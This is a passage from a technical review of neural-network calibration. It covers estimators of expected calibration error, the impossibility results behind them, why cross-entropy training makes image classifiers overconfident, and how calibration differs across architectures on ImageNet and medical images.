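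To compare these options, they needed image classifiers whose true calibration was known almost exactly. They used CIFAR-5m, a set of about five million synthetic images made to resemble CIFAR-10, and estimated the true calibration curves of three convolutional networks from a million held-out images. They then applied six post-hoc corrections to each network and ran the estimators on only 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 test images.

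No estimator was best at everything. The piecewise linear fit came closest to the true calibration curve, with an average error of 0.0063 against 0.0095 for 15 equal-mass bins. The same 15 bins with debiasing were among the best at estimating the ECE itself, as was beta calibration, which fits a curve with three parameters. Beta calibration's ECE estimate for top-class confidence was off by 0.0044 on average. Isotonic regression was best at ranking the six recalibration methods, but its ranking for top-class confidence had a correlation of only 0.66 with the true ranking. If the ECEs of two recalibrated networks differ by less than half a percentage point, even a good estimator may put them in the wrong order.

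Kernel smoothing avoids bins by averaging over nearby predictions, with closer ones counting more. The smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran spreads each residual A − C over neighbouring confidences with a bell-shaped curve, adds up the spread residuals, and divides the total absolute area by n. The width of the curve needs no tuning because the method picks the width that equals the resulting error, so residuals are smoothed more for a network with a larger error. Residuals of opposite sign still cancel within that width, so the result is not the ECE itself.

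V-ECE, the method of Berta and colleagues, uses held-out data to avoid the upward bias. It divides the test set into five parts and, for each part, trains a recalibrator on the other four. V-ECE uses the recalibrator only to predict whether the true accuracy at a given confidence is above or below that confidence. Suppose 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.80 and 72 are correct, so accuracy minus confidence is −0.08. If the recalibrator estimates the accuracy at 0.75, which is below 0.80, V-ECE reverses the sign and adds 0.08. This is the correct gap, even though the estimated accuracy is wrong. If the recalibrator estimates 0.83, V-ECE keeps the minus sign and adds −0.08. Such mistakes can only lower the expected result, so on average V-ECE does not exceed the true error. Berta and colleagues raise negative totals to zero, which weakens this guarantee slightly. They recommend a recalibrator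 that applies temperature scaling and then corrects the remaining miscalibration with a series of small decision trees.

They tested it on classifiers of tabular data, such as bank and census records. They replaced the real test labels with labels drawn from a known calibration curve, which a separate model had learned from real outcomes. The results below are for 176 two-class classifiers with a median true error of 0.012.

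| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Share of estimates above the true error |
|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% |

V-ECE was only slightly more accurate than 15 equal-mass bins, and it ranked classifiers less accurately than some simpler methods. Its rankings of eight classifiers within each dataset had an average correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with the true rankings, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for smooth ECE. A method can overestimate the error and still rank classifiers correctly if it overestimates all of them by the same amount. V-ECE had a clearer advantage at measuring the error of the whole probability vector in problems with more than two classes. It recovered about 70% of that error, while a kernel method, the only other established method in the test, almost always overestimated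 it. Ordinary ECE uses only top-class confidence, which is a two-class problem (right or wrong), so the table is more relevant to it, though image classifiers may have differently shaped errors.

### Comparing neighbours, and what no estimator can do

The noise in a squared gap arises because squaring the average residual multiplies each residual by itself. Multiplying the residuals of two different images avoids this. If the images have the same confidence, the chance parts of their residuals are independent, so the expected product is exactly the squared gap. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) use this fact in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* to build an estimator, rankECE, which has no bins and nothing to tune. It sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next, and divides the sum of the products by n.

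The expected value of rankECE is never negative and never above the true squared ECE. The shortfall is at most (v + 1)/n, where n is the number of images and v is the total amount by which the true gap between confidence and accuracy rises and falls across the confidence range. If the gap varies reasonably smoothly and there are thousands of images, the shortfall is negligible. But rankECE uses only about n of the possible pairs of images, so it is imprecise. On 10,000 perfectly calibrated predictions with confidences near 0.7, chance moves it by about 0.002, while a uniform gap of 0.03 would contribute only 0.0009. The debiased estimator with 15 bins has a chance error of about 0.0001 on the same data and would easily detect that gap, although it would miss errors that cancel inside a bin.

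Some assumption about smoothness is unavoidable. Chatterjee and Barber restate an impossibility result for any network whose confidences can take every value in some interval around c. For every estimator of the squared ECE and every size of test set, there is a distribution of images and labels for which the estimator's expected value is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.105 at c = 0.7.

Test data alone cannot determine a network's ECE, because no two test images have exactly the same confidence. Suppose that all confidences are very close to 0.7 and 70% of the predictions are correct. Each prediction may have had a 70% chance of being right, which makes the squared ECE zero. Or the network may always be right at some confidences and always wrong at others very close to them, which makes the squared ECE about 0.21. A finite test set looks the same in both cases, and an estimate halfway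 between the two values is off by 0.105 either way. Real networks are very unlikely to behave in the second way, but the test data cannot rule it out.

Berta and colleagues prove a different limit, which holds even without this problem. If a network always gives one of two classes a probability of 0.5, and that class's true frequency is θ, its calibration error is |θ − 0.5|. With n labels, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in θ. The absolute error has a sharp corner at θ = 0.5, which no polynomial has, so no estimator of it is unbiased, however large the test set. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial, so debiasing can be exact for it.

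Changing a network's confidences can also make its calibration error measurable. Kumar and colleagues fit a scaling curve and then replace each confidence with the average scaled value in its bin, so many images share exactly the same confidence. With 100 bins, the method's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 and about a fifth of histogram binning's on ImageNet. However, the user can no longer tell which predictions in a bin are more confident.

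### What a comparison of ECEs should report

A reader can calculate the noise floor only if the authors state the number of test images, the number and type of bins, and whether the gaps are absolute or squared. Reporting ECE with several bin counts, such as 15, 30 and 100, shows whether the ranking depends on the number of bins.

Reporting each network's own floor is better still. Researchers can estimate it by keeping the network's confidences and simulating whether each prediction is correct, with a probability equal to its confidence. The ECE of these simulated outcomes is what a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences would score, and a thousand repetitions give its average and range. An observed ECE inside that range is no evidence of miscalibration. If the observed ECE is above the range, a debiased estimate or V-ECE gives a better idea of the size of the calibration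 error.

One can estimate how much the difference in ECE between two networks varies by resampling the test images many times, using the same images for both. As Roelofs and colleagues point out, resampling measures variance and not bias, so it does not replace calculating the floor. It also does not capture the randomness of training. Measuring that requires several training runs of each method. The images used to fit the temperature must be separate from the test images, or the rescaled ECE will look too low.

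Wrong test labels bias an ECE estimate, and a larger test set does not remove the bias. If 5% of the images in a two-class test set are mislabelled at random, a perfectly calibrated network with 0.98 confidence appears to be right only about 93% of the time, so it looks overconfident by about 0.05. Hanada and Futami show that averaging several annotators' labels or taking a majority vote does not in general remove this kind of bias. They correct for it by estimating each annotator's error rates. Anyone comparing very accurate networks should therefore report how reliable the test labels are.

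Every ECE should be reported with accuracy and a proper loss, because a model that makes the same prediction for every input can have a low ECE. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ranked 21 classifiers of tabular data by a measure closely related to ECE, and a model that always outputs the overall class frequencies had the best average rank. Reporting accuracy also makes the conclusions less dependent on the choice of bins. Minderer and colleagues found that the ranking of networks by ECE alone changed between variants of the measure, but the set of networks that no other network beat on both accuracy and ECE rarely changed.

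## Why cross-entropy training makes networks overconfident

Cross-entropy is a proper loss, but training minimises it over a fixed set of images, usually in many passes. Once a network classifies all of these images correctly, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 still lowers the loss. This scaling raises the network's confidence on new images without changing its accuracy on them.

### How growing logits raise the test loss

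Suppose a two-class network gives each image a logit of c for the class it predicts and −c for the other. The difference between them, the margin, is 2c, and the confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−2c)). The network is right on all training images and wrong on 10% of test images. Its average losses are

training loss = log(1 + e^(−2c))

test loss = log(1 + e^(−2c)) + 0.1 × 2c

The extra term in the test loss arises because a wrong prediction costs 2c more than a right one.

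| c | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Confidence minus test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Raising c from 2 to 3 lowers the training loss by 0.016 but raises the test loss by 0.18. The test loss is lowest at c = 1.10, where confidence equals the test accuracy of 0.9. Below that value the network is underconfident, so larger logits improve its calibration until c reaches 1.10. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) makes a similar point for any number of classes. A wider margin always raises confidence, but this adds to the ECE only in bins that are already overconfident and whose accuracy does not improve.

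As c grows without limit, the confidence approaches 1 and the calibration gap approaches the test error of 0.10. Temperature scaling reverses the growth. At c = 3, for example, a temperature of 2.7 brings the confidence back to 0.9.

The growth slows down but does not stop by itself. The training loss falls at a rate of 2 × (1 − confidence) as c increases, which is 0.24 at c = 1 and only 0.005 at c = 3. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out the long-run behaviour for linear classifiers. They assumed that a flat boundary can separate the two classes of training examples and that training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. After t steps, the weights are approximately

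w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

Here ŵ is a fixed vector whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As the number of training steps t increases, the training loss shrinks like 1/t and the weights grow like log t. Each tenfold increase in t adds about 2.3 (ln 10) to the margin of the training examples nearest the boundary.

The direction of the weights converges slowly, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t, so the boundary can keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. Meanwhile, the loss on any test example that stays on the wrong side of the boundary grows like log t. The test error rate can therefore fall while the test loss rises. The theorem covers linear classifiers without weight decay, and Soudry and colleagues extend it to deep networks only when a single layer is trained, under restrictive conditions.

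### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues drew attention to the problem in deep networks by comparing LeNet with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The ResNet made far fewer errors, but its raw ECE was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet. Its test NLL was lower, at 1.50 against 1.66, so its probabilities were better overall despite their poor calibration. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's NLL by 0.45 and LeNet's by only 0.01.

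The table gives their raw results for several convolutional networks. The last column compares each ECE with the test error, which is the upper limit on ECE for a network that is overconfident in every confidence bin.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Raw ECE | ECE ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 | 5.91% | 3.28% | 0.55 |
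| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-32 | 6.96% | 4.52% | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 26.45% | 10.37% | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 28.00% | 15.00% | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 22.57% | 6.28% | 0.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |

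LeNet's low ratios are consistent with the logit-growth account, since a small network probably cannot classify all its training images correctly. The ImageNet networks also have low ratios, perhaps because 1.28 million training images are much harder to fit than the 45,000 used for each CIFAR dataset.

Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time on CIFAR-100 to find out which ones affected calibration. They trained ResNets of different depths with 64 filters per layer, and 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters. ECE rose substantially with both depth and width, even where the test error fell. The smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated too. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network during training, to a six-layer convolutional network made it slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates (the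 size of each training step). Networks trained with less weight decay also had a higher ECE.

They explained the effect of size by saying that a larger network can reach a lower training loss, which requires higher confidence. But they wrote that "we cannot claim causality", and they did not explain why these changes hurt calibration while improving accuracy. Deeper networks differ from shallow ones in how fast they train and how well they generalise, as well as in how many images they can fit.

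They also tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, a regulariser that randomly skips layers during training. At epoch 250 (after 250 passes through the training images), they cut the learning rate to a tenth, and test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. The NLL then rose for the rest of training, while the test error improved from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its predicted classes. The temperature that best fitted held-out images also rose throughout training, as expected from the worked example, where the best T is 0.9 at c = 1, 1.8 at c = 2 and 2.7 at c = 3.

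Later measurements of similar networks also found overconfidence, but a weaker link with depth. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, fitted a temperature T to each of eight convolutional networks, and every T was above 1. On CIFAR-100, a 20-layer ResNet had an ECE of 10.2% and a 56-layer one 14%, in line with the 2017 pattern. But VGG19, which has only 19 layers, had the highest ECE, 19.9%. The most accurate of the CIFAR-100 networks, the newer RepVGG-A2, had the lowest, 5.3%. Clarté and colleagues downloaded the CIFAR-100 networks already trained, so differences in training may account for part of the spread.

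### Which images account for the rising loss

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, repeated the training-curve experiment with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and measured the test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. They trained for 350 epochs and divided the learning rate by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. The average test NLL and the ECE both rose from epoch 150. The misclassified images caused the whole increase in NLL, since the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Similarly, in the worked example, the loss on a correctly classified image falls from 0.13 to 0.002 between c = 1 and c = 3, while the loss on a misclassified one rises from 2.1 to 6.0.

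The network trained with cross-entropy became more confident in both its correct and incorrect predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to growing weights. Enlarging the last layer's weights alone scales up all the logits, and cross-entropy reaches zero on the training images only if the weights become infinitely large. They compared this network with three others trained with focal loss, a modified cross-entropy that gives less weight to images the network already classifies confidently. At first the cross-entropy network had the smallest last-layer weights of the four. Between epochs 150 and 250, as it became miscalibrated, its weights grew larger than the others'.

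Stopping training early limits the growth, but it also stops accuracy from improving. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest ECE on held-out images, the cross-entropy network had a lower ECE on test images but a significantly higher test error.

Training curves show that the weights and the miscalibration grow together, but not that one causes the other. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration* (Hedges, 2025) tests this by limiting the growth of the weights. The method removes the component of each gradient parallel to the current weights, so each step mainly changes their direction and barely changes their length. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels, the resulting networks were as accurate as ordinarily trained ones but had a lower test loss and were less overconfident. For a simplified version of the method, Hedges proved that training settles at a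 point where the loss can be reduced further only by scaling up the confidence, not by improving the decision boundary. This is good evidence that weight growth causes some of the overconfidence, though it comes from one small-data setting.

### Overconfidence with plenty of training data

Overconfidence can also arise when a model is too simple to fit every training example. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, studied logistic regression, which multiplies the inputs by a vector of weights and turns the result z into a probability with the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). They assumed that the inputs are Gaussian, that the labels follow such a model with true weights w*, and that the number of training examples n is much larger than the number of weights d.

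Even in this favourable case, they proved that the fitted classifier is overconfident at every predicted probability p above 0.5, when d and n are both large. The gap is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of training examples about halves it. The proof starts from an exact formula. If the fitted weights are ŵ and the angle between ŵ and w* is θ, predictions of p are correct with probability

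E[ σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w*‖ sin θ · Z ) ]

Here ‖w‖ is the length of a weight vector, σ⁻¹(p) is the logit that gives probability p, and E averages over a standard normal variable Z. If ŵ is too long, the first term is smaller than σ⁻¹(p), so predictions made with confidence p are right less often than p. An error in the direction of ŵ also shrinks the first term and adds the random second term. This randomness lowers the average further because σ flattens near 1, so a fall in the logit lowers σ more than an equal rise raises it.

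Suppose the true weights have length 2, and the fitted weights have the same length but point 30 degrees away. Predictions of 0.9 are then correct only about 83% of the time. Noise in the training labels always tilts the fitted weights somewhat, and tilted weights have to be shorter than the true ones to give calibrated probabilities. Fitting without a penalty does not shorten them.

Simulations with 100 weights and 400 to 10,000 examples matched the theory almost exactly. Bai and colleagues also fitted logistic regression to the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images in five classes, where the theory's assumptions about the inputs do not hold, and again found overconfidence. They then replaced the real labels with ones drawn from the fitted model, so that the model was correct by construction. The overconfidence worsened, so a poor match between the model and the real labels cannot be its only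 cause.

Whether the model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues obtained underconfidence with a σ built to bend upwards just above zero, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Their theorem does not cover regularisation, but they note that a penalty on the weights will generally improve calibration if it shortens the weight vector without turning it much further from the true direction.

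Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate the length of the weights from their direction in a related model, where the inputs of each of two classes form a Gaussian cloud. The error rate depends only on the direction, as does the refinement error, the loss that no correction of the probabilities can remove. The direction also determines a number that they call the expertise level. The classifier is calibrated when the length of its weights, in suitable units, equals that number. Training does not keep the two equal, but temperature scaling can always make them match.

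This helps explain why the test error of the 2017 ResNet fell while its NLL rose. Guo and colleagues described the network as gaining accuracy at the expense of good probabilities. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and found that they reach their minimum at different epochs. The refinement error was still falling after the total loss had started to rise. Later epochs therefore gave better predictions but badly scaled confidences, which a fitted temperature could correct.

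### When minimising the loss does give calibration

Some networks trained with cross-entropy, including many recent image classifiers, are well calibrated without any correction, so an explanation of overconfidence should also account for why these networks are not overconfident. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected proper loss. A classifier can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible classifier.

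They also prove a version for classifiers that are only nearly calibrated. It allows only smooth adjustments of the output, which a few extra network layers could carry out. For squared loss, let G be the most that such an adjustment could lower the loss, and let S be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that small changes in the predictions cannot alter abruptly. Then

S² ≤ G ≤ 2S

If no smooth adjustment can lower the loss by more than 0.0004, S is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for cross-entropy.

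A model too rigid to make such adjustments can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In one of the paper's examples, class 0 is spread evenly over the numbers from −3 to 1 and class 1 over those from −1 to 3. Between −1 and 1 the classes are equally likely, and outside that range only one class occurs. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps. At 0.9, the best curve is overconfident, giving class 1 a probability of about 0.79 when the true value is 0.5. At 1.1, it is underconfident, giving about 0.83 when class 1 is certain.

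Deep networks are flexible enough to avoid this problem. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that if a simple adjustment of the outputs could lower the loss, training would normally have found it already, though they call this informal and speculative. They do prove that adding a penalty for complexity keeps the calibration error small if the penalty is weak and adjusting the outputs adds little complexity.

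The theorems of Błasiok and colleagues concern the loss on the whole population of images, so they do not cover the difference between training and test images. The researchers offer an informal explanation for that difference. Earlier image classifiers fitted small training sets completely, so a low training loss did not imply a low test loss. Recent ones learn from datasets so large that the two losses are nearly equal.

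### Calibration on the training images

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, measured the difference between training and test calibration. They start from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|

They then make two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that training ECE is usually close to zero, even while the network still misclassifies many training images. The second is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error. If both hold, a network that errs about as often on new images as on its training images must be well calibrated.

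They tested this on car and truck images from CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10. They trained a small vision transformer for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. Early on, its test error was above 20%, but its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images. As it began to fit the training images, its training ECE fell towards zero, while its test ECE rose until it was close to the test error. When a network saw fresh images in every epoch, its test ECE stayed low. Five other kinds of network, including ResNets and DenseNets, also stayed within the bound during training, as did networks trained on all ten classes.

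Once the network classifies every training image correctly, being calibrated on those images requires a confidence of 1. This harms calibration on new images, because the high confidence carries over to them but the network's accuracy is lower. With unlimited training, its test ECE would approach its test error, as in the worked example.

For such networks, however, the second claim adds very little. If the training error is zero, it implies only that the test ECE is at most the test error, which is automatically true of any network that is overconfident throughout. The claim is more informative for networks that do not fit all their training images. Carrell and colleagues prove neither claim and say that neither holds universally.

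### Where the explanations agree and what they leave open

In all these accounts except the overlapping-classes example, overconfidence comes from the limited number of training images. In logistic regression it shrinks in proportion to d/n, and in the CIFAR-5m experiments it hardly appears when the training images are always new. In all the accounts, the error is largely one of scale, because the logits are too large for the accuracy on new images. This would explain why dividing the logits by a single temperature works so well.

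These theories are less useful for predicting how overconfident a particular network will be. Logit growth explains the direction of the error, but the size of the error depends on when training stops, the learning rate and any penalty on the weights. The logistic regression results do not cover the effect of depth, and Błasiok and colleagues do not establish which networks will meet their condition after training on limited data. Carrell and colleagues give an upper limit, which does not explain why DenseNet-40 had an ECE of 10% on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-110 had one of 17%, although their test errors were nearly the same. None of the theories explains why batch normalisation made calibration worse in the 2017 experiments.

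*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports that ECE closely follows sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around the current weights. Both rise when the curvature reaches the highest level at which training is stable for the chosen step size, peak at about the same time and then fall. This correlation alone does not show that sharpness causes miscalibration, because confidence also affects the curvature. For a two-class prediction with probability p, the second derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), which shrinks as p approaches 1.

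In the Gaussian model of Berta and colleagues, a regulariser that only shortens the weights lowers the raw ECE of an overconfident classifier but gives no advantage after temperature scaling. One that turns the weights towards the best direction lowers the refinement error, and this improvement remains after temperature scaling. The two effects are less cleanly separated in deep networks.

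## Which architectures are overconfident and which are underconfident

Some of the most accurate networks of 2020 and 2021 were well calibrated without any correction, and several newer ones are underconfident. These measurements contradict the general rule that more accurate networks are worse calibrated, which many researchers inferred after the 2017 experiments linked overconfidence to depth and width.

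### Families of networks on ImageNet

In 2021 Minderer and colleagues tested the claim on 180 networks from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. The networks included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which also cuts the image into patches but processes them with fully connected layers. One of the convolutional families was BiT, a set of ResNets pretrained on a large labelled collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet. The researchers fitted temperatures on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and measured ECE on the other 40,000, using 100 equal-mass bins.

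Before any correction, the vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT networks were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and the two ImageNet networks from the 2017 experiments. Most of the networks were still slightly overconfident.

Temperature scaling made the differences between families clearer. At any given accuracy, vision transformers then had a lower ECE than BiT networks. BiT networks in turn had a lower ECE than SimCLR (ResNets pretrained without labels) and ResNeXt-WSL (convolutional networks pretrained to predict the hashtags of social media photographs).

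Within most families, the larger networks had a slightly higher ECE but made fewer errors. For example, the larger of two vision transformers had an ECE of 1.7% and an error rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.0% and 19.4% for the smaller one. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the larger network's higher ECE, because it usually adds more to the ECE of the less accurate network. ResNeXt-WSL was an exception, since its larger networks had a lower ECE and made fewer errors.

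A user may still prefer the larger network. Minderer and colleagues calculated each network's total penalty when the user can reject uncertain predictions for a fixed penalty and incurs a larger one for a wrong prediction. The larger vision transformer had the lower total penalty at every combination of penalties and rejection rates they tried. It made nearly eight fewer errors per 100 images, which outweighed the difference in ECE.

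The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. These are the ECEs of two BiT networks after temperature scaling, by the number of pretraining images:

| Network | 1.3 million | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.85% | 1.82% | 1.85% |
| ResNet-101, three times as wide | 2.72% | 3.11% | 2.36% |

Longer pretraining had the same effect as a larger network. It cut the wide ResNet-101's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Since neither size nor pretraining explained the differences between families, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture was probably a major cause. They speculated that networks without convolutions benefit from fewer built-in assumptions about image geometry. But the comparison did not control for differences in the families' training recipes.

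### Hundreds of public networks and thousands of small ones

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, evaluated 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public software libraries. Across all of them, ECE had almost no correlation with accuracy or with the number of parameters. Within single families the correlation was often strong, but its direction varied. Among 12 networks of the convolutional RegNetY family, the more accurate ones nearly always had a higher ECE (a rank correlation of 0.98). Among 28 networks of the XCiT family, a type of vision transformer, the more accurate ones usually had a lower ECE (−0.89).

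Some fitted temperatures were above 1 and others were below 1, so the libraries contained both overconfident and underconfident networks. Temperature scaling improved the worst-calibrated families most, but the ranking of families changed little. One exception was HardCoRe-NAS, a family designed by automated search, whose fastest members had the lowest ECEs after scaling.

Of the networks Galil and colleagues compared, a group of vision transformers had the best calibration before temperature scaling and remained among the best after it. A very small vision transformer had the lowest ECE before scaling, at 0.54%. Other vision transformers with similar architectures did clearly worse, and Galil and colleagues could not find out why. They also compared pairs of networks that differed only in whether they were trained with knowledge distillation, in which a network learns to match the output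 probabilities of another, called the teacher. Distillation lowered ECE more than any other training method they compared, even when the teacher was poorly calibrated. Training can therefore change calibration considerably without a change in architecture.

In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) varied the architecture while keeping the training recipe the same within each of two groups of designs. They measured the calibration of 117,702 small convolutional networks, training each of 39,234 designs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and 16-by-16-pixel images. A design's calibration on one dataset poorly predicted its calibration on another. Calibration on CIFAR-10 and on the reduced ImageNet was uncorrelated across all designs, and negatively correlated among the 1,000 most accurate.

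The effect of size also depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few size groups and then improved, while on the reduced ImageNet it got worse with size. Widening the networks raised ECE from about 3% to 8% on the reduced ImageNet but changed it only modestly on CIFAR-10. Among networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, the reverse of the 2017 pattern.

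Choosing an architecture for its calibration reduced ECE very little. An automated search for the most accurate design found one with 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an ECE of 4.2%. When the search used a score that gave calibration three times the weight of accuracy, it found one with 93.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.9%. In the 2017 experiments, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of overconfident networks by far more.

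The benchmark also found almost no correlation between a network's ECE before and after temperature scaling, and Tao and colleagues saw the same in 11 vision transformers. So a low raw ECE is a poor guide to which network will have the lowest ECE after scaling. Noise is probably part of the reason. Increasing the number of bins from 15 to 100 doubled the ECE after scaling, and increasing it to 500 quintupled it. If all the remaining error were noise, the ECE would have grown by factors of about 2.6 and 5.8. Much of the ECE measured after scaling may therefore have been chance, which would hide any real correlation.

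### Newer networks that are underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older networks with three newer ones on ImageNet, using publicly available trained weights for all six. The older networks were a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer, which processes the image in small windows. The newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with design features borrowed from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Hekler and colleagues fitted the calibration corrections on a tenth of the validation images and measured ECE on the rest, using 15 bins with equal numbers of images.

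The newer networks were more accurate but had a higher raw ECE, and their reliability diagrams showed underconfidence. The older ones were overconfident. The paper gives these figures for one network of each kind:

| Network | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |

If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 77%, while its accuracy is 86%. On raw outputs, the more accurate network is much worse calibrated, consistent with the old claim, but it is underconfident rather than overconfident. After temperature scaling, it is slightly better calibrated than the other network. A perfectly calibrated network of similar accuracy would have a measured ECE below 0.6% on this test set, so both networks still have some real calibration error.

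Temperature scaling barely changed the Swin transformer's ECE. More flexible corrections, including isotonic regression, gave lower ECEs than temperature scaling for all six networks. Some of the remaining error therefore varies with confidence in a way that a single temperature cannot correct.

The trade-off between accuracy and raw calibration is based on only six networks and may not hold more widely. Calibration can differ even between networks with the same architecture. The smaller vision transformer of Minderer and colleagues was about as accurate as the one in the table but had an ECE of 1.0%.

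Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, tested a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, each trained in two ways. The supervised versions learned from labelled images, first from a large version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and then from the usual one, and both reached 85.5% accuracy. The CLIP versions learned to match 400 million images with their captions. They classified ImageNet images by comparing them with the class names, without training on the ImageNet labels, and reached 66% to 67% accuracy.

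Both CLIP versions were overconfident. Both label-trained versions had a lower ECE, and Vishniakov and colleagues describe them as slightly underconfident, though the evidence they discuss comes mainly from drawings and other artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes. ConvNeXt was better calibrated than the transformer among the label-trained versions, but slightly worse among the CLIP versions. Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that training data and objectives may matter more than architecture, contrary to the 2021 study. They could not separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, because the CLIP versions differed from the label-trained ones in both.

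CLIP training does not always lead to overconfidence, either. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP networks well calibrated for their accuracy. Galil and colleagues added a classification layer trained on ImageNet and measured an ECE of 1.3% for the best CLIP network, lower than for 96% of the networks in their collection. Both groups used OpenAI's original CLIP networks. Vishniakov and colleagues used reproductions from the OpenCLIP project, which they suggest is why their result differed.

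### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four of the architectures on medical images: ResNet, ConvNeXt, the vision transformer and BEiT. They used four datasets.

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans | 109,309 | Four conditions |
| Chest X-rays of children | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

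For each task, they replaced the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only the new layer for a few epochs, then trained the whole network with lower learning rates for the early layers. They chose the settings with the best cross-validation accuracy, without regard to calibration.

The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. ConvNeXt's high raw ECE on ImageNet therefore cannot be a fixed property of the architecture.

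Hekler and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that convolutions suit medical images because they pick up local patterns such as edges and textures at several scales. The smallest dataset is weak evidence because it has only 780 ultrasound images. Even if all of them had been used for testing, a perfectly calibrated network with confidences near 0.9 would have had an ECE of about 3% by chance. The agreement between the four datasets is more convincing than the result from any one of them.

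Post-hoc correction helped about as much on the skin images as on ImageNet, but less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods, although isotonic regression had done better on ImageNet. This is probably because flexible corrections like isotonic regression need more held-out images than small medical datasets provide.

Newer pretrained networks also need correction on medical images. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) adapted three pretrained networks, each in three ways, to detect diabetic eye disease. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE of all nine classifiers on both test sets. However, one classifier's probabilities got worse overall on the second test set, where its Brier score rose from 0.180 to 0.190.

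### Whether training recipes cause the underconfidence

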